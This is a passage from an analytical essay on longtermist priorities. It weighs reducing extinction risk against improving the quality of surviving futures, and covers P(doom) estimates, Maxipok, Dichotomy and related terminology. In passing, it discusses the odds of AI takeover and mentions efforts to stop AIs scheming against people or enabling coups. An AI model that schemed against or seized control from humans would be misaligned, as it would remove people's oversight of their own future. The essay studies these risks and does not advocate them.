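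Somebody who accepted his guess and put the chance of such a takeover at 40% would give a 10% chance of extinction from takeover and a 30% chance of takeover without extinction. These figures show how much of their worry concerns futures in which people are alive, but not how bad those futures would be. If the AIs did nothing worthwhile in any of those futures, the whole 30% would count as a failure to Survive. If the AIs did enough good in half of them to make that half worth 0.2, only 15 percentage points would count as a failure.

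For the same reason, Greenblatt thinks that changing his estimate from 25% to 10% or 90% probably shouldn't much affect what people do. On the views he has in mind, a takeover is bad mostly because it means losing control of the future. The change should matter much more to someone who cares only about keeping people alive.

Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, used past events to roughly estimate how much control over the world advanced AI should be expected to gain. This estimate was far higher than the odds of extinction, and he concluded that existential risk, including permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two. But expected control of 30% could mean a 30% chance that AI controls everything or a certainty that it controls 30% of everything. Only the first clearly implies a 30% chance of disempowerment.

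People tend to drop careful definitions when they compare such estimates. One example is "P(doom)", a popular name for a person's estimate of the danger from AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a list of these estimates as probabilities of human extinction, but the definition in its footnote refers to "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Amodei, who gave a 10–25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". These estimates are fair evidence for the paper's claim that many experts fear a catastrophe. The paper then discusses what "avoiding extinction" would require, but neither man, as quoted, says that everyone would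 die.

### What people would pay not to die

Public support raises the same difficulty as the risk estimates. MacAskill and Trammell's figure of over $1 trillion starts from the value of a statistical life, which the US government uses to estimate how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. Forethought's supplement puts that value at around $10 million. Avoiding a 0.1-percentage-point risk of death is therefore worth $10,000 to each person, or $3.4 trillion across about 340 million Americans.

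MacAskill and Trammell don't expect anyone to spend such sums, but they think part of this support could appear once people recognised the danger.

In the discussion Tremlett hosted, Christopher Clay doubted that the value of a statistical life reflects what the public wants. He thought it had more to do with governments avoiding blame, and noted that they spend much more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett saw it as a measure that departments use to choose between investments. He argued that the US would spend far more to free a few hostages and probably neglects cheap ways of saving lives elsewhere. He didn't think a number meant for small trade-offs could be used to value avoiding extinction.

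These objections cast more doubt on the exact figure than on the basic claim. If the true value were a third as high, Americans would still be willing to pay over $1 trillion, and hardly anyone doubts that people strongly want to stay alive.

A more serious problem is that the calculation covers only the deaths of everyone in the United States, about 4% of humanity. The result would be the same if everyone else survived and civilisation recovered, which would not be an existential catastrophe. Each person's $10,000 is for their own safety and includes nothing for the future that extinction would prevent.

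It also doesn't include anything for avoiding disempowerment. MacAskill adds that most people "really don't want to die, or to be disempowered in their lifetimes". This is plausible, and people have risked death to avoid living under a tyrant. But the value of a statistical life doesn't measure how much they would pay to avoid disempowerment. They might pay nearly as much as they would to avoid death, or a tenth as much, and the amount would surely depend on whether the new rulers were cruel or generous.

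The words "in their lifetimes" also limit the argument. If people gradually lose influence to AI over 150 years while living standards keep rising, nobody alive today may ever have a selfish reason to object. The argument gives even less support to preventing a safe but limited future, which most people would probably want to live in.

MacAskill also uses people's fear of death to argue that existential risk can be high only if there has been "some truly major failure of rationality". Rohin Shah, a commenter on the post, replied that such failures are normal. He gave the example of ageing, which has killed almost everyone who escaped other causes of death, even though people spend more on their local sports teams than on research to prevent it. MacAskill answered that people are much more anxious to avoid dying in the next ten years than later, and almost never do anything they know has a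 5% chance of killing them.

Another reader, David Mathers, objected that each AI company might expect its rivals to build dangerous systems anyway. A company that stopped would then do little to protect its own staff, and everyone could end up in danger without anyone being especially irrational. So even a universal wish to survive might produce little effective work on survival.

### How bad people think extinction would be

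In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published experiments with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States on why people think extinction is bad. Most participants thought humanity should prevent its extinction. In the main experiments, participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and a catastrophe that kills everyone.

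Nearly everybody ranks these outcomes in the same order, so the psychologists asked which difference was greater. Someone who thinks mainly about the deaths should choose the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying, because it involves four times as many deaths as the difference between 80% and 100%. Someone who thinks mainly about future generations should choose the second difference, as in the earlier comparison of two nuclear wars.

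In the basic version, only 23% of the British participants chose the second difference. The share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, and to 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. Both changes make the immediate deaths less prominent. Explicitly describing humanity's long future also raised the share, though not to a majority.

The largest effect came from a version in which humanity, if it avoided extinction, would have a very long future without war or crime, with people much happier than today. In this version, 77% thought the difference between 80% and 100% dying was greater.

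This is somewhat encouraging for longtermists, because it suggests that many people agree with their reasoning once they have a good future in mind. But it also means that people's opinion of extinction depends partly on how well they expect the survivors to flourish. In the willingness-to-pay argument, the wish to survive and the wish for a better future are quite separate sources of support. In this experiment, however, it was the promise of a better future that made most people see extinction as uniquely bad.

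The experiment can't show how much people would give up for that future. Participants could take its happiness for granted, whereas a donor has to pay for a small chance of improving an uncertain future. None of the versions included a question about disempowerment either. Someone who thinks losing a world without war would be terrible might not mind if AI ran that world.

### Talking about death

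Scott Alexander argued in a 2022 essay on longtermism that people who want to prevent existential risks should mostly just say that everyone might die. If AI or an engineered pandemic could kill you and everybody you know within a few decades, you don't need a theory about future generations to want to stop it. He accepts that longtermism and concern for people alive today could lead to different actions, but thinks they seldom do in practice. Talking about the distant future may therefore put people off without changing what they would do.

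The experiments partly support him, since most participants thought first about the deaths and his message appeals to that concern. In the discussion with Tremlett, David Moss accepted that extinction may be the more popular idea, but suggested that this might not hold for specific projects. "Promoting democracy", for example, might appeal to more people than reducing risk from AI, though he said his initial research did not suggest this.

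Alexander's case is strongest for work such as better pandemic defences, which would prevent deaths that matter whatever one thinks about the far future. It is weaker for the other outcomes that the term "existential risk" covers. Someone who gives money because AI might kill their children may not agree that a comfortable life under AI would be a catastrophe, or that humanity must settle other galaxies.

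A single appeal can combine these claims. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Its author expects that humanity could be "completely disempowered and go extinct", either suddenly or through gradual disempowerment, and argues that other kinds of resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. This is consistent for someone who believes gradual disempowerment would end in everyone's death. A reader who thinks people would live on under AI needs a different argument, because resilience would still matter in that case.

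The difference may not matter much for a ban. A ban that worked would prevent AI takeovers whether or not they would have killed anyone, so people who fear death and people who fear disempowerment could both support it. Alistair Stewart wants a pause mainly to prevent suffering, but many of the people he is asking to support one might want it anyway.

Almost everybody wants to stay alive, but people disagree about which values should shape the future, so a donation to prevent deaths does not show which values the donor would support. This would matter if an organisation raised money by warning about death and then spent it on choosing the values of AIs that will rule the galaxy. In Tremlett's discussion, Tyler John described attempts to change humanity's long-term direction as "longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified.

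## Whether the contrast adds anything to existential risk

Many researchers would say that stopping AI from killing people and choosing a future civilisation's values both reduce existential risk. If they are right, "flourishing" may just be a new name for part of an existing field. The argument for this has three premises:

1. An existential catastrophe is a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.
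2. If humanity settles for a mediocre future, it permanently loses most of its potential.
3. Work on flourishing makes it less likely that humanity will settle for a mediocre future.

It follows that work on flourishing reduces existential risk, and contrasting the two would be like contrasting medicine with surgery.

Bostrom gave a short version of this argument in 2013. Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, had suggested that people who care about the far future should look for any lasting improvement in humanity's trajectory, meaning the broad course of its wealth, technology, culture and happiness over time. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be only the most extreme example. In a reply that Beckstead published with the essay, Bostrom said that the concept of existential catastrophe already covers many such changes, because getting permanently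 stuck in "some radically suboptimal state" is an existential risk. He did not claim that it covers all of them, and each premise of the argument has exceptions.

### How much flourishing work the argument covers

The second premise depends on how mediocre the future is. A future worth 0.1 falls 90% short of the best feasible one, but a future worth 0.6 falls only 40% short, which isn't most of our potential. Yet the missing 0.4 is four times as much as humanity would lose if extinction replaced a future worth 0.1. A shortfall can therefore be too small to count as an existential catastrophe and still matter more than something that does count. (On Greaves's definition, it also matters how likely the better future was.)

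"Settling" could also mean accepting a mediocre society for now, which would not be a permanent loss. But a longtermist has little reason to work on problems that later generations will solve anyway. Beckstead describes two kinds of problem that might persist. People's values might change so much that they no longer see a problem, or they might get stuck with a bad standard because it is too hard to replace, as happened on a small scale with the QWERTY keyboard. Work on flourishing that matters in the long run mostly concerns such problems, so requiring permanence excludes less of it than one might expect.

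Some people doubt that anything except extinction has effects that last so long. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism, and reply that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. A dictator might at first be secure for only ten years, use them to find a way to hold power for another twenty, and in that time acquire AI that could keep the regime in place indefinitely. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* questioned the last step. An AI that kept learning about the world might come to understand its own goals differently, and if it sometimes acted at random, it might eventually let the regime fall.

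These doubts separate extinction from everything else, not flourishing from existential risk, because they apply equally to the permanent dystopias that Bostrom and Ord count as existential catastrophes. MacAskill and Assadi point out that a persistence sceptic should try to maximise the chance that some civilisation of human origin survives. This would leave out AI alignment, since an AI that killed everyone would still be a civilisation of human origin.

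A mediocre future may also come about without any event that we could call the catastrophe, as in Greaves's example of never settling another planet. If we counted such a future as an existential catastrophe anyway, along with every other outcome that falls far short, "existential risk" would mean only the chance of falling far short. The argument would then succeed because we had widened the term to fit it.

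The third premise leaves out improvements that are too small to avert a catastrophe. Suppose several groups divide the galaxies, and the ones with good values get 45% instead of 40%. If the other groups do nothing worthwhile, the future is worth 0.45 instead of 0.4, and nobody has prevented an existential catastrophe under any of the definitions. But small improvements can be worth a lot. In MacAskill and Trammell's main example, raising F by one percentage point is worth as much as raising S by eight.

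A defender of the argument could reply that many small gains are small changes in the chance of a large loss. If a campaign for better values raises expected value by 5% because it makes a permanent dystopia less likely, it reduces existential risk. This reply works for that campaign, but not for the group that gets a few more galaxies, because that group's gain is small in every future where it occurs.

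The argument therefore covers a large part of flourishing work, namely attempts to stop humanity from irrevocably settling for far less than it could achieve. Anyone who accepts the first premise should not treat that work as a rival to existential risk reduction. Moderate shortfalls and small lasting gains fall outside the argument, so they still need another name.

### Two readings of "okay outcome"

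Maxipok is Bostrom's rule of maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which he defines as any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If a future that falls far short of the best is not OK, people who follow the rule are already pursuing flourishing. If only futures with almost no value are not OK, they treat a future with 10% of the best future's value as no worse than one with 80%.

Each reading can lead to bad choices. In an invented example, the future has a 20% chance of being worth 0, a 60% chance of being worth 0.1 and a 20% chance of being worth 0.8. On the narrow reading, only a future worth 0 is not okay. On the broad reading, a future worth 0.1 isn't okay either.

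| What we do | Chance of an okay outcome, narrow reading | Chance of an okay outcome, broad reading | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 80% | 20% | 0.220 |
| Turn 10 points of extinction risk into mediocre futures | 90% | 20% | 0.230 |
| Turn 5 points of mediocre futures into very good ones | 80% | 25% | 0.255 |
| Turn 1 point of mediocre futures into very good ones | 80% | 21% | 0.227 |

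Someone who follows the narrow reading would always choose to reduce extinction risk, even over the option in the third row, which adds three and a half times as much value. Someone who follows the broad reading would choose the last row over reducing extinction risk, even though the last row adds less value, because to them replacing extinction with a mediocre future achieves nothing.

MacAskill and Assadi describe a case in which both readings fail. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5% less valuable at all later times. They calculate the overall impact of an action as

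(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript 1 means we take the action, and 0 means we don't. The first product is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. If K₀ is 1, the government's existential impact is 0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, so forming it would make things worse by 0.04.

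People who follow Maxipok should still form the government. Reading "okay" more broadly doesn't change this, because a permanent loss of 5% would be too small to count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom said that losing a tenth of our potential would not be existential.

### A rule of thumb

Bostrom called Maxipok a rule of thumb at best, and did not offer it as "a principle of absolute validity". Cotton-Barratt, in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, therefore thinks it is a "type error" to ask whether Maxipok is false. Every rule of thumb gives some wrong answers, so Maxipok should be judged by how often it gives good ones, compared with other rules the same people might have followed.

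The version of Maxipok that MacAskill and Assadi reject is much more demanding. Under this version, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible reduction in existential risk. Cotton-Barratt doubts that he would have endorsed this even when he generally accepted Maxipok. He also objects that a single better action would refute it, whereas people who give up a rule of thumb need to know how to find better actions.

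MacAskill and Assadi suggest some projects, such as temporarily banning space settlement and requiring governments to reauthorise major treaties periodically. But Cotton-Barratt is right that they don't show that looking for such projects would do more good than following Maxipok. The essay *Blueprints (& lenses) for longtermist decision-making* considers proxy goals, including Maxipok, and calls for more discussion of how they compare.

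The strong version is older than MacAskill and Assadi's work. Bostrom wrote in an earlier paper that, for certain utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four". In *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, Arepo (2022) complains that longtermists came to treat the rule of thumb as something like an absolute principle without anyone rigorously defending the change.

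Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* defended the rule on practical grounds, arguing that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on how to decide. Only the narrow reading has this advantage, because the broader one would require governments to agree on which surviving futures fall far short, which is again a disagreement about values.

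### Do futures cluster at the extremes?

The two readings would lead to the same choices if hardly any futures lay between the very good and the very bad. In his reply to Beckstead, Bostrom wrote that existential risk is a more useful concept if likely futures divide fairly sharply into these two groups, and less useful if they vary continuously. MacAskill and Assadi call the sharp division Dichotomy. In their precise version, almost all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero value and one at some high value, and nothing we do can move the future outside them.

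Bostrom expected such clusters because he thought many sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best possible course. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity. Just as an object that comes close enough to a planet falls into orbit or hits it, a society good enough to achieve 1% of what is possible might be bound to reach 90%. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or could avoid hearing any argument that might change his mind.

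There is also an economic argument for convergence. People soon have enough for themselves, but someone who wants to do good can always do more. As a civilisation gets richer, even people who care only slightly about morality should therefore spend almost all their extra wealth on it. MacAskill and Assadi answer that some selfish desires have no limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than anybody else. People may also spend their wealth on mistaken moral goals, such as filling space with temples to their god.

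The reader who doubted that lock-in would last had an answer to the second point. If I want to help chickens and you want to help cows, sharing information won't bring us together. But if we both want to do whatever is morally right, and are both unsure what that is, sharing our evidence should make our opinions more alike. This is a reason to expect agreement among people who have that open-minded aim and are willing to listen. It doesn't solve the problem of the dictator, and people could also converge on a mistake. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that if a great future is hard to reach, we will most likely get there through partial agreement combined with trade between groups that still disagree.

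A second defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, low enough that almost any surviving civilisation would approach it but not so low that we already have. MacAskill and Assadi's main objection is that the badness of suffering may not be limited in the same way. Making a hellish world ten times bigger seems to make it about ten times worse, even if making a wonderful world ten times bigger may not make it ten times better. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, futures worse than nothing could vary enormously in how bad they are, and even a tiny chance of the worst ones might make human survival bad on average.

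The same reader thought that vast numbers of miserable lives were unlikely, because people who would prefer to die could end their lives. But farm animals already have no such escape, and a digital mind might be unable to switch itself off.

The third defence is that the best use of resources, which MacAskill and Assadi call "valorium", may be far better than almost any other. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. A civilisation that made anything else would achieve almost nothing by comparison. To support this view, we would need to know how the best uses compare with the ones people are likely to choose. It isn't enough that most ways of arranging matter are surely worthless. Most also don't produce a working car, but carmakers still make cars because people choose what to build.

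The evidence on how much better than ours the best possible experiences could be is thin and comes from human experience. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But our sensations of light, sound and weight increase much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work in the same way. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to compare ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives with three days of the best possible experience followed by years that are neutral on balance. A reader who thinks the ten years are better doesn't think the best possible experience is over a thousand times better than their own best ones. But other kinds of mind might be capable of much more, and MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

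Even if valorium exists, different groups might divide space among themselves. If groups that make it control a third of the resources, the future is worth about a third of the maximum, and other shares would give other values. The reader objected that this might support Dichotomy if there were enough groups. Suppose there are 10,000 equal groups and each independently has a 30% chance of using its share well. If we survive, the future is then almost certain to be worth between 0.29 and 0.31 of the maximum. Futures would form two clusters, one at extinction and one near 0.3. But raising every group's chance to 40% would move the second cluster to 0.4, so we could still gain a great deal by improving the futures in which we survive.

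Finally, MacAskill and Assadi argue that we should be unsure about all of this. Someone who gives Dichotomy a 50% chance should still expect many futures to fall in between, because there is also a 50% chance that Dichotomy is false. This changes if the best futures would be enormously better in the worlds where Dichotomy holds, since those worlds would then dominate the calculation. MacAskill and Assadi think this reasoning goes too far. If we give extra weight to a theory because it makes the best uses of resources a thousand times better than the rest, we should give even more to one that makes them a hundred thousand times better, unless it is at least a hundred times less likely, and so on without end.

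Given these arguments, nobody should be confident in Dichotomy as MacAskill and Assadi define it. Cotton-Barratt also finds that version implausible, and guesses that Bostrom would not have supported it. He is more sympathetic to the weaker claim that most things we could predictably lock in, if they take us away from the best outcomes, leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had. Those lock-ins would then be existential catastrophes themselves. He accepts exceptions, such as a division of the universe in which a good civilisation gets half.

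If the weaker claim is true, preventing bad lock-ins usually means preventing existential catastrophes, and the redundancy argument applies to most work on flourishing. But Cotton-Barratt offers the claim as an intuition, and even a few exceptions could matter a lot if they were the easiest lock-ins to influence. Another commenter thought that nearly everything depends on whether humanity works out carefully what to do with its future. Without such a process, the future would probably be worth close to nothing; otherwise its value would depend on what share of resources people used in line with the conclusions. The values of possible futures would then cluster near zero and spread widely above it, which supports only half of Dichotomy.

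### Is the contrast worth keeping?

One reason to keep the contrast is that people who work on existential risk may not do the work that their definition covers. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, argues that we lose most of the future's value by failing to reach a near-best future, but that only about ten people work specifically on reaching one. (Bentham's Bulldog is a blogger who works for Forethought.) In the essay's example, there is a 10% chance of extinction. If we avoid it, there is a 10% chance of a near-best future, and the other futures are 1% as good. Removing the whole risk of extinction is then worth as much as making a near-best future about 1.2 percentage points more likely, given survival. (The essay has 1.9, but its own assumptions give 1.2.)

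The figure of ten people depends on whom one counts. The essay's suggestions include preventing AI-enabled coups, stopping AIs from scheming against people, regulating AI for safety and slowing its development. Many people already do such work to prevent existential catastrophes. Other suggestions, such as rules for dividing up space or rights for digital minds, get much less attention. The gap in existential risk work therefore seems real but narrower than "flourishing", and naming the neglected projects would describe it more precisely.

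Distinguishing between reducing existential risk and improving humanity's trajectory may also lead people to consider different interventions. Beckstead thought that someone trying to reduce existential risk would tend to list specific dangers and plan against each one, for example by deflecting an asteroid. Someone trying to improve humanity's trajectory might put more into education, science or better political systems, which could lead to many unpredictable improvements. Bostrom replied that nothing in Maxipok requires direct methods. He was right about the rule, but Beckstead was describing how people tended to use it.

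The case for dropping the contrast is that we could compare the expected value of actions directly, and that once we have those values, the labels can't help us and might mislead us.

Bostrom warned Beckstead that weakening a principle far enough leads to something like "maximize expected good", which is safe from objections but has "perfect sterility". People who want to improve the future need some way to decide where to start looking, because nobody can first estimate the value of every possible action. The contrast between survival and flourishing therefore helps a foundation decide which kinds of project to investigate. Once it has two actual proposals, it should estimate what each would change and stop asking whether they serve survival or flourishing.

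### Other ways of describing the same futures

Better terms might prevent some of the mistakes in these comparisons. The forum's voters disagreed about whether an AI that killed everyone would count as a survivor. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, a tiny change in the value of a mediocre future could reverse the ranking of the two problems. People who follow Maxipok can overlook lasting changes that are too small to be catastrophes.

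Arepo would rather ask separately how much life the future contains and how good that life is. Arepo objects that an "existential catastrophe" may not seem like a catastrophe to anyone alive at the time. If everyone came to believe that creating more happy people isn't important, and so lived contentedly on Earth until the Sun died, total utilitarians would have to call this change of mind an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favours counting those extra people but thinks the terminology shouldn't assume that they count.

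Arepo also thinks that "permanent" and "unrecoverable" add little. Ord writes that dystopias must eventually end, and that humanity is then more likely to go extinct or collapse than to recover. If so, most of what we lose in a dystopia is the long future that we never reach. Any setback, even the 2008 financial crisis, may slightly lower our chances of reaching that future, so Arepo would rather estimate by how much than sort disasters into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. Arepo would ask how likely civilisation is to reach the stars, rather than whether it could recover its present technology.

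These proposals would avoid the problem with the cut-off, because they treat differences of degree as such. They would also make small changes visible. But somebody who asks about quantity and quality separately can't always multiply the answers to get the expected total. Suppose the future is equally likely to contain 100 billion people with an average welfare of 1 or 10 billion with an average welfare of 9. The expected number of people is 55 billion and the expected average welfare is 5. Multiplying them gives 275 billion, but the expected total welfare is 95 billion. The forum's voters would also still have had to decide whether an AI civilisation that reached the stars counted as ours.

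In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws a curve of humanity's value at each moment. The area under the curve is the value of our whole future, and the area between two curves is the value of changing one into the other. Ord names four simple changes to the curve. An advancement brings everything forward by a fixed amount of time, and a speed-up makes everything happen faster. A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every moment, and an enhancement raises it by the same proportion.

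Suppose humanity would be worth 10 units per century for 10,000 centuries, or 100,000 units in all. An immediate 1% risk of extinction reduces the expected total by 1,000 units, and lowering the whole curve by 5% reduces it by 5,000. The strong world government would remove the risk but lower the curve, so we should reject it because it would lose 4,000 units on balance. This comparison needs no cut-off, since even a small change is measured by how much it adds to or removes from the area under the curve.

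Ord's curve therefore deals with two of the three mistakes, but not the forum's mistake. Voters would continue the curve after our deaths only if they thought AI successors were part of humanity. Drawing it might at least have made them notice that they disagreed about this. The word "trajectory" is less reliable than the drawing. Beckstead counts preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme example of a trajectory change, whereas *Past and future trajectory changes* excludes it by definition.

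MacAskill's alternative is "viatopia", which *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes as a temporary state in which society can guide itself towards a near-best future. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, an interview from February 2026, presents it as his positive vision for society after superintelligence. People can work towards a viatopia without agreeing on what the best future looks like, as long as the society they bring about is able to find out and willing to act on the answer.

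The idea resembles Ord's Long Reflection, and Bostrom suggested something similar to Beckstead in 2013. He thought people with different moral views could agree on trying to create a civilisation that settles moral questions well where they can be settled, and finds widely acceptable compromises where they can't. The disagreement over survival and flourishing matters less for this goal, because a society could fail to reach it either by destroying itself or by irrevocably adopting bad values.

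*Categorizing longtermist cause areas* nevertheless classifies working towards viatopia as increasing flourishing, separate from ensuring survival. A donor who used that classification could conclude that preventing a pandemic does nothing for viatopia. The term is also vague, since somebody has to judge how capable of guiding itself a society must be. It would count against the strong world government, which reduces the moral diversity that a society might need to find its mistakes, but it doesn't settle whether removing a 1% risk of extinction would justify that reduction. Viatopia is a promising aim, but we would still need a scale of value to make that comparison.

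All three of these vocabularies leave open whether AI successors count as survivors. MacAskill's four activities come closer to settling this, because they separate futures that humans control from futures that AI controls.

### Five things to state

No choice of words will make every assumption obvious, so anyone who compares work on survival with work on flourishing should state five things:

1. **Whose survival.** This might mean human beings, all intelligent life that began on Earth, or only beings that can have experiences. One reader of Arepo's essay complained that terms such as "humanity" and "future people" make readers forget about animals, even if the author has defined them more broadly.
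2. **Over what period.** Getting through this century is a different achievement from becoming safe for good.
3. **The zero point.** The author should say which future is worth 0, and whether aliens or another species from Earth might use the resources if we don't.
4. **The cut-off.** This is the value below which a surviving future counts as a failure. It helps to repeat the calculation with a higher and a lower one.
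5. **Whether human control counts in itself.** If it does, the author should say roughly how much of a future's value would disappear if people lost control but everything else went well.

A donor could state their assumptions in a few lines, for example: "Conscious AI successors count as survivors. I consider only catastrophes before 2100. Total extinction is worth 0, and I assume that nobody else would use the galaxies. Surviving futures worth less than 0.001 count as failures. Human control matters only for its results." Someone who thinks that losing control would be terrible even under a kind and wise AI could change the last assumption, recalculate, and see whether the donor's ranking still holds.
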